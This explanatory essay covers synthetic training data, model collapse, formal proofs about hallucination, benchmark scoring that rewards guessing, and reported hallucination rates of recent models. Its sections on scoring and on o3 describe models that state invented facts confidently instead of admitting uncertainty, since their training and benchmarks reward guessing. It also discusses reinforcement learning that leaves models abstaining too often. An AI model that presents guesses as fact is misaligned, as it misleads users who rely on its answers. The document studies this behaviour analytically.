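The last two rows extrapolate to infinitely large models or ensembles. The best ensemble that the researchers trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as if it had been trained the standard way on 3.75 times as much text. Ensembles take a lot of computation to run, but a single small model can keep most of their advantage. One trained on the original text plus text generated by an ensemble of eight models kept 83% of that ensemble's advantage.

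In a more realistic test, they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages. A combination of eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens.

The pretraining experiments went up to 1.6 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's training set is about 20,000 times larger. Kim and colleagues predict from their fitted curves that the fivefold gain would persist, though they call those curves noisy. Even if it did, with training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, it would postpone the exhaustion of human text by only 1.9 years.

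### Rephrasing human text

Instead of repeating the same sentences in training, developers can have another model rephrase a page, keeping the facts but changing the wording. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on Moonshot's technical report, the company's engineers had a model rewrite factual text chunk by chunk and turn mathematical text into something like a student's study notes. Two other projects, Nemotron-CC and BeyondWeb, also rework web text for very large training runs.

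The most systematic test is Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of text generated by a 7-billion-parameter model. For the rephrased kind, the model rewrote web pages in clear encyclopaedic English or as questions and answers. For the textbook kind, it wrote chapters from keywords or an outline.

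Models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least with larger amounts of data. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text. Textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. Mixing one-third textbook-style text with web text beat web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a two-thirds share did worse than web text alone.

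The difference between the two kinds may be due to where their content comes from. A rephrased page still contains what a person wrote, whereas nearly everything in a generated textbook, including its mistakes, comes from the generator. This explanation is also consistent with the finding that generators with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably produce better training data. Kang and colleagues, who tested only one round of generation, saw no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but mixtures with textbook-style text did show the pattern that theories of collapse predict.

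The fivefold to tenfold figure probably overstates what a leading company would gain. The web text in the comparison was unfiltered, so part of the benefit may come from cleaning it up, which large developers do anyway. The researchers also measured loss partly on Wikipedia articles and other relatively polished text, which is closer to encyclopaedic rewriting than to the average web page. A high share of generated text also worked less well for larger models, and leading companies train the largest ones.

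Newer research is testing the limits of rephrasing. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) rewrites each real document many times as a Wikipedia-style article, mixes the rewrites with the originals and measures how the loss changes with the number of rewrites. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varies the prompt, the generator and the source text separately, then uses the best combination to build FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion generated tokens, about 1.5% of the size of DeepSeek's training set.

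### What a checker adds

Rephrased text takes its information from the original page, but when a model writes its own answers, something else has to separate the good ones from the bad. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) studied this with a problem whose answers a computer can check exactly. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to work out the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. The model's answers were within 1% of the correct values 20.2% of the time.

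The model then produced 50 candidate answers to each problem. At least one candidate was correct for 60.4% of the problems, but the candidate the model rated most probable was correct for only 19.2%. The model could often produce the correct answer without being able to recognise it. A checker that can recognise it supplies the missing information. A choice among 50 candidates carries at most about 5.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50), which is very little, but the model could not have supplied those bits itself.

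Feng and colleagues trained a new model on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the size of the original dataset, and it did worse than the model that wrote them. When they kept only the correct answers, the new model was nearly twice as accurate as the model that wrote them.

The checker doesn't have to be perfect. In a simplified setting with two possible answers and unlimited generated data, let p be the generator's error rate, r the share of right answers that the checker keeps, and w the share of wrong answers that it keeps. Feng and colleagues prove that training succeeds if

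p < r/(r + w)

This is the same as requiring that right answers outnumber wrong ones after checking. If the generator is wrong 80% of the time and the checker keeps every right answer, the checker may let through just under a quarter of the wrong ones. The eigenvalue model could beat its generator even when trained on data in which the checker had let through about half of the wrong answers, probably because a model can also learn from answers that are nearly right.

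News summaries were harder because there is no single correct summary. The researchers trained Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professionally written summaries, had it summarise all the articles, and compared several ways of choosing which of its summaries to train on. The best method kept those that shared the most words with the human summaries. Training on the top eighth of these worked better than training on every human summary in the collection, but the researchers used the same word-matching score to select the summaries and grade the final models, which inflates the result.

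That checker needs human summaries, however, and a developer who already has them for every article has less reason to generate more. Replacing it with Llama 3, which writes better summaries than Llama 2, worked no better than choosing at random. Llama 2's own selection did help, apparently because it favoured easy articles from a larger pool than it had first trained on. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* reports more encouragingly that a better model can serve as a checker. Together, these results suggest that a second model's value as a judge depends on whether it catches the first one's mistakes, which a high score on the task itself doesn't guarantee.

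### The objection from information theory

Some critics argue that no amount of checking or rewriting can help in the end, because a model can't learn about the world by talking to itself. The formal version of this argument rests on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let W be the state of the world, X the text that people have written about it, and Y the text that a model generates after training on X. If Y depends on W only through X, then

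I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Generated text can't contain more information about the world than the human text it was derived from.

Suppose, for example, that someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 100 times and gets 60 heads. The best estimate of its chance of heads is 60%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. An analyst who then simulated a million tosses of a 60% coin and treated them as real would report a standard error of 0.05 points, but would know no more about the actual coin, because learning more requires tossing it again.

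The theorem is correct, but it doesn't limit how much a model can improve by thinking about the information it already has. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero used no human games, and the rules of the games and its training procedure fit into a short description. By the usual measures of information it learned almost nothing, yet it played better than any person. Those measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out the best move in every chess position from the rules alone. For anyone with limited computing power, working out the consequences of the rules is most of the difficulty.

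Finzi and colleagues therefore propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. Random noise scores low because there is nothing to learn, and so does very repetitive text, because a model learns it almost at once. Computation can increase epiplexity, even though it can't increase information in the older sense. The researchers add that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

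Kim and colleagues found that language models, too, can leave information in their training data unused. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on their 200 million tokens, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on the real and generated text together. The new model was clearly better than the first. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the first model had not extracted all the information in the original text.

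The objection therefore holds for only some kinds of knowledge. Computation can settle whether a theorem follows from its axioms or whether a program has a bug, because the answer depends entirely on what is already written down. But whether a new drug causes liver damage depends on its physical effects. If everything people have written fits both answers equally well, no amount of reasoning will decide between them, and training a model on its own guesses will only make it more confident. Many useful discoveries need both computation and experiment, since a model might combine two published findings into a promising hypothesis that someone still has to test.

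### Questions without a cheap checker

Villalobos and colleagues expected that AI systems would eventually have to learn from the real world, for example from their users or from experiments, to surpass human knowledge of it. They considered synthetic data promising where answers are easy to verify, as in mathematics, programming and games, but were unsure about other areas. Many other tasks are hard to verify. A company can run a program's tests in seconds, but nobody has a quick test for whether a legal strategy will persuade a judge, a historical interpretation is sound or a reorganisation will help a business. Human experts can grade such work, but this is much more expensive and they often disagree.

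Slow checks affect the forecast dates in a way that slow computers don't. If each experiment takes a month and the next depends on its result, five years allow only 60 rounds, or one if each round is a three-year clinical trial. Running experiments in parallel helps, but it can't shorten that sequence.

How much this delays AGI depends on how AGI is defined and how it is reached. The AI Futures Project's early dates rely on automating coding and AI research, where tests and benchmark scores provide many fairly easy checks, although judging which research idea is worth pursuing is much harder to automate. A shortage of human text is unlikely to block that route by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's stricter definition also covers occupations in which feedback takes months and experts disagree about what counts as good work. Under that definition, the lack of easy checks is a more serious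 obstacle than the shortage of human text.

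## The proof that language models must hallucinate

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give a typical example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Some critics argue that language models will always hallucinate, and that a system that makes things up could hardly replace a lawyer or an engineer. They can cite two kinds of proof. The first is statistical and describes a real effect of pretraining, but a model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". The second comes from the theory of computation and applies to every possible computer program, so it is a weak objection to language models in particular.

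### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A forecaster who predicts the yearly average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies the idea of calibration to generated text. If a model is calibrated, the statements it writes with a given probability appear in human text with that same probability on average. For example, 1,000 statements that the model writes with a probability of one in a million each should together make up about 0.1% of comparable human text.

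Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. If a model gave some large group of statements too much total probability, training could reduce the loss just by scaling down the probability of every statement in the group. Later training can undo this calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and less so after RL.

### Facts that appear only once

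Kalai and Vempala's proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Their example is a sentence about what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, and birthdays are similar. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn the rules, so there is no statistical reason for it to get sums wrong.

The proof needs an estimate of how often new text will mention a fact that the training data lacks. Alan Turing devised one, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about someone whose birthday appears only once. A statement removed at random has a 20% chance of being one of those 200, in which case the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. So about 20% of new birthday statements will probably concern people whose birthdays are missing from the data. Kalai and colleagues call this 20% the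 singleton rate.

A calibrated model trained on this data must give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen, because they make up about that share of the birthday statements in human text. But it has no way to pick out the correct dates. If all 365 dates are equally likely, it will get one in 365 of these birthdays right, so about 19.9% of all the birthday statements it generates will be false, even though the training data contained no errors.

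In general form, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms allow for lucky guesses and for chance variation in the training data. Kalai and Vempala considered only models that write without a prompt. The 2025 paper adds prompts and training data that includes "I don't know", and its small terms for birthdays are

2/364 + (35 + 6 ln N)/√N

where N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, a billion examples give a minimum error rate of about 19%, but a million give only about 8%. The paper's statement that a base model should err on at least 20% of such facts is therefore an approximation for large datasets. The researchers also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of about 20%, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum in this setting.

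More data may not solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural datasets a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the dataset becomes. Model collapse also removes these rare facts first.

Most of the proof's assumptions favour the model. For instance, it assumes the training text has no errors, so real error rates could be higher. But it also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. That assumption fails if Alexa Wilkins eats the same lunch every day, because a model can learn her habit and guess correctly.

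The theory does not explain well why models often invent books and articles. Real titles usually appear in many places, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may lack the capacity to store all the titles. The singleton rate is therefore only one cause of hallucination. Still, experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm its role, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed *Nature* version of their paper.

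### From writing a statement to judging it

The 2025 paper reaches the birthday result through a more general argument, which covers other kinds of error too. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and half are random errors. The task is to sort them. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

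error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of human text that does.

The proof deals separately with the two possible sorting mistakes. If the model accepts a false statement, that statement appears in the test with probability 1/(2E), but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/E. Such mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to the writing error as to the sorting error.

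The model can also reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected ones make up a share q of human text, which adds q/2 to the sorting error. Since the model is calibrated to within δ, at least q − δ of its own output must fall below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can make up at most V/E of the output, because there are at most V of them and each has a probability of 1/E or less. The rest of the output below the threshold is false.

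The bound is nearly exact for a single unseen birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all and misclassifies half the test. The theorem then gives a minimum writing error of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual error is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

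Anything that makes it hard for a model to recognise valid statements will also cause it to generate false ones. Sometimes the cause is a poor model rather than missing information. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, probably in part because it reads tokens instead of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells out the word and counts correctly. Better methods can fix such errors, but a model can't work out someone's birthday by reasoning if the training data doesn't contain it.

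### How a model can escape the bound

The theorem allows a model with a large δ to make no errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated in the technical sense, because it writes "I don't know" far more often than people do, but no user would mind that in itself.

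The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* overstates what the paper proves. The bound applies to base models, which have had only pretraining, whereas every major chatbot has had further training. Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, rejects that conclusion because models can abstain.

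Abstaining does make a model less useful. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues. It shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The program with the database is an extreme case of the second failure. Neither result establishes how many right answers a practical system would have to give up.

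The bound also concerns facts that matter little for most definitions of AGI. A good lawyer doesn't know a stranger's birthday either, and looks it up if a case depends on it. A model with a search engine can do the same, though it may still guess when the search finds nothing. The singleton rate doesn't limit how well a model can draft a contract or find a bug, so the proof by itself gives no reason to change an AGI forecast.

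*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that the original framework defines a fact as anything that the distribution of documents can contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that is absent from Wikipedia. Taken literally, this would count a correct new discovery as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala anticipated part of the problem, noting that a separate definition of truth would leave their results unchanged. They also restrict the proof to arbitrary facts, meaning those a model could not work out.

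### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much broader claim. They treat a language model as a program that returns an answer to every question, and truth as a function f that gives each question exactly one correct answer. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, however much it trains, it still disagrees with f on at least one question. Their proof uses diagonalization, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others:

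1. Take a class of models that a program can list one by one, such as all those that answer in polynomial time, which includes every existing language model. List each model at every stage of its training as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on.
2. List every possible question as question 0, question 1, question 2 and so on.
3. Define f so that the correct answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, and so on down the list.
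4. Every model in the list now gets at least one question wrong.

The result becomes stronger if the correct answer to question n differs from the answers of models 1 through n. Model 5, for example, is then wrong on question 5 and every later question, so each model makes infinitely many errors. The same construction works against any single program.

The argument is valid, but step 3 defines the correct answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number answers. If question 4 is "What is 2 + 2?" and model 4 answers "4", then the correct answer in the world of the proof is not 4. The theorem shows that no training procedure succeeds in every conceivable world, but that isn't evidence that training fails in the actual world.

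The proof also doesn't use any special property of language models. It applies to every program that answers questions, and to people if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Human experts are generally intelligent even though they would fail this test, so failing it isn't a reason to think that AGI is far off.

Errors can be infinite in number and still extremely rare, just as infinitely many whole numbers are multiples of a billion, though only one in a billion is. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, and argue that the inevitability of hallucinations cannot explain the practical problems of language models.

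Xu and colleagues give some more concrete examples. Listing all strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2^n steps, so a program that must finish in polynomial time will fail once n is large enough. No program can decide every question of entailment in first-order logic. These limits are real, but they also apply to people and all other software, and a system can decline to answer. The formal definition would count even "I don't know" as an error, but in their discussion the researchers accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They claim only that a model that answers some unseen questions will hallucinate "in some formal world".

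They also state that the theorem does not apply to models that get information about f from outside their training examples, such as from a database or a search engine. Many current products have these tools. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) nevertheless presents the proof as a reason why models can't fully correct themselves and need outside help. That conclusion follows if a model has to be right about every possible f, but nobody needs a model to do that.

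### Why tests reward guessing

Models still invent birthdays after training intended to stop them, even though they could abstain. The second half of "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) attributes this to how models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and abstaining has none, so guessing always has the higher expected score.

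Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, another language model grades each response out of ten, but the instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could still score lower than a helpful answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and models, so techniques that reduce hallucination but also lower accuracy appear to make models worse.

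The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) × L

points from answering. This is positive only if p/(1 − p) is greater than L. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the examiner should therefore set

L = t/(1 − t)

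The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2 for t = 0.75, which the *Nature* version corrects.) The table shows the expected score from answering at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Penalty L | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
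| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. Otherwise a model has no information about whether a wrong guess would be harmless, as in a quiz, or dangerous, as in advice on a lift's weight limit.

They illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With no scoring rule stated, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong. Ordinary grading ranks o4-mini higher. When told that mistakes carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its earlier low score was therefore partly due to its caution.

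The *Nature* paper also tests a simple way to reduce hallucination. A model answers each question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The next table shows the effect on SimpleQA when the questions mention no penalty. The rates of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point or so because of rounding.

| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
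|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check lost every model some right answers, but prevented roughly two to four wrong ones for each right one lost. It is therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which is surely true of most professional work. But GPT-5 declined about 44% of the questions, and in a real job somebody else would have to answer them or find a source.

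With open rubrics, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero (where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining). Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though they abstained more often than at lower penalties. They would have done better to answer "I don't know" to every question. This is a more serious problem for the abstention argument than either proof, because a model must recognise its doubtful answers before it can withhold them.

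The evidence that benchmarks cause hallucination to persist is also indirect. The experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour a particular remedy, but not that developers would adopt the rule or that training under it would make models more reliable. The researchers concede that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so a model that abstains well when given one might still misjudge which threshold is appropriate in ordinary conversation.

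### Training models to abstain

An obvious next step is to use these scoring rules as the reward in RL. In GRPO, a common method, the model responds to each question several times, and training makes a response more likely if it scores above the average for that question. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining can never score above average, so training doesn't reinforce it.

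A fixed intermediate reward for "I don't know" can instead make a model abstain too often. Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times, giving seven wrong answers and one abstention. The abstention scores best, so training makes it more likely. Once all eight attempts are abstentions, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing more from that question. *KARL* (2026) reports this failure, which it calls an "abstention trap", in a pilot study with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions. Early in training, the model abstained before it had explored enough to find correct answers, which blocked gains in accuracy and sometimes reduced it. KARL's solution takes the model's existing knowledge into account. The pilot model has only 8 billion parameters, and a frontier model that starts with more correct answers might avoid the trap.

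*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a similar collapse in RL that penalises errors, and proposes a repair. According to its title, abstention can remove the learning signal from the reward and disable the KL anchor, a term that normally keeps a model close to its starting point.

*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) uses a different reward for questions about dates and changing facts. The model earns a full point for replying "No Answer" when a question has no answer, but nothing for the same reply when an answer exists, so excessive caution isn't rewarded. However, if the model can tell that a question has an answer, guessing still scores at least as well as admitting that it doesn't know. The reward therefore trains a model to spot unanswerable questions more than to recognise its own ignorance.

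The trade-off between right and wrong answers also persists in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining across several models and datasets, and found that developers can use it to choose fewer hallucinations or higher accuracy. The best setting depends on the task, since a wrong drug dose is far more harmful than an unanswered question, while a wrong idea for an experiment may waste only an afternoon.

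## OpenAI's o3 and hallucination rates since

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which were better at mathematics and coding than the earlier o1 but invented more facts about people. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the report on tests and safety published with the models, includes results from PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions on publicly available facts about people. It reports that o1 hallucinated on 16% of the questions, o3 on 33% and o4-mini on 48%.

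Sceptics took this as evidence that scaling was not fixing hallucination. If models made things up only because the technology was immature, a stronger model from the same company should have hallucinated less. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* put the results under the heading "New models show no improvement". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) doubted that the rise from 16% to 33% deserved dozens of headlines, and noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA.

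### Why o3 scored worse than o1

The card also gives results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues later used. For each test it lists the share of correct answers and a hallucination rate. On SimpleQA the two figures add up to about 100% for o3 and o4-mini, so the hallucination rate is apparently the share of all questions that the model got wrong. The last two columns below are calculated on that assumption.

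| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | +31 |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | +26 |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | −12 |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | +3 |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | −2 |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | −59 |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more right ones and more wrong ones. The PersonQA results support this: o1 answered 63 of every 100 questions, while o3 answered 92, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. So o3 was mostly guessing where o1 had declined to answer. The extra answers are worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about 70% as much harm as a right answer does good.

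OpenAI explained o4-mini's result by saying that smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more. This explanation is incomplete, because its earlier small reasoning model, o3-mini, had a hallucination rate of only 14.8% on PersonQA. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed more research to understand the results.

Kalai and Vempala's proof applies to arbitrary facts of this kind, but it doesn't explain why one reasoning model guesses more than another. The cause could well be rewards that don't penalise wrong answers, though the system card doesn't include a test of that explanation.

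### How a better model can have a higher hallucination rate

Later figures are hard to compare because "hallucination rate" has at least two meanings. OpenAI's SimpleQA rate divides wrong answers by all questions. The most widely cited independent test, AA-Omniscience, uses a different denominator. Its first version had 6,000 expert-level questions on business, law, health, the humanities, science and software, and it measures what a model knows without looking anything up. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition from a company that compares AI models, gives three results:

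accuracy = right / all questions

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + withheld)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. This is useful to know, but it isn't the chance that an answer is false, because it leaves out every question the model got right. A hypothetical score sheet for 100 questions shows how much the two can differ.

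| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 28 |
| Withheld | 30 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30% | 28% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 43% | 32% |
| Net score | +10 | +32 |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 50% | 70% |

The new model gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, so a larger share of its answers are correct. But its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 70%, because it declines far fewer of the questions that it can't answer correctly.

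A very low hallucination rate can be equally misleading. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, and it must have declined to answer nearly every question it didn't know. The net score is harder to game this way, since a model that always abstains gets zero. But it rests on the assumption that a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right one does good.

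### Results without web search

OpenAI made little progress on SimpleQA in 2025. The August version of GPT-5 got 46% right and 49% wrong, and the October version 44% and 52%, according to an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. o1 and o3 had scored about the same. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did much better, getting only 28% wrong before Kalai and colleagues added their consistency check. It declined almost no questions, so its lower error rate came almost entirely from answering more questions correctly rather than from greater caution.

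Progress on AA-Omniscience has been steadier. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that soon after the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. When the test launched, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%, and Artificial Analysis (2025) put the rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at more than three times that. In the spring of 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis's table with a net score of 33, and by the autumn GPT-6 Astra had reached 44.

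The most accurate models also gave fewer wrong answers by the autumn. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in the spring, at 57%, and a net score of 20, so it must have answered 37% of the questions wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in the autumn, got 67% right and 24% wrong by the same calculation. But it still gave wrong answers to nearly three-quarters of the questions it didn't get right.

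In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so version 1.1 doesn't continue the earlier series. Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. From the published scores one can work out roughly how Carbon and Fable dealt with each 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partly right | Hallucination rate |
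|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |

(The first row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Fable gives nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. A user who can easily spot mistakes might prefer Fable, but Carbon is probably the better choice for anyone who can't.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, had a hallucination rate of 59%, up from 50% for its predecessor, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen had a rate of only 8%. A higher rate doesn't prove that Astra gives more wrong answers, as the invented score sheet illustrates. But Astra would give fewer wrong answers than its predecessor only if the share of questions it failed to get right had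 fallen by more than about 15%.

The gap between companies is more informative than the rise. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon scored almost the same on Artificial Analysis' general index of ability, 62 and 60, but their hallucination rates were 59% and 11%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all large language models share one fixed tendency to make things up. It suggests that much depends on how a company trains its models to respond when they are uncertain, although Carbon's caution also means that it withholds many answers.

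Anthropic's tests fit the same pattern of growing knowledge and persistent guessing. Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly, up from 41% for Opus 4.6, and was unsure about 12.9%, so the remaining 27% must have been wrong. These figures come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's unofficial presentation of Anthropic's results.

### Results with web search and in ordinary conversations

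A model that can look things up depends less on memory, and most people who use a chatbot at work have search available. OpenAI compared its models on real ChatGPT questions with browsing switched on:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
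| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

Here o3 was no worse than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before it answers. GPT-5 with extended reasoning made about a third as many wrong claims as o3 and nearly as many correct claims. This is some of the best evidence that a company can reduce hallucination without making a model useless, though it comes from OpenAI, which makes the model.

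OpenAI's later figures look better still, but it is risky to combine them with the earlier ones into one trend. Aigazine reports from the GPT-5.2 system card that GPT-5's reasoning version made wrong claims 1.1% of the time and major errors in 7.3% of responses, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in the earlier test. The two rates moved so far in opposite directions that the prompts, the grading or the model version must have changed. Within the newer test, which an AI model graded, GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 did better, with 0.8% and 5.8%.

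OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default ChatGPT model, produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*. The claimed reduction was 37.3% on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors.

OpenAI changed the hallucination rates in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on the day the model launched. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies and found that Astra's rate had gone from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to give its best estimate of the available models' performance. They also made the relative improvement look bigger, since Astra's rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. Astra had the lower rate in both versions, but a measure that can halve within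 hours is not precise enough to extrapolate from.

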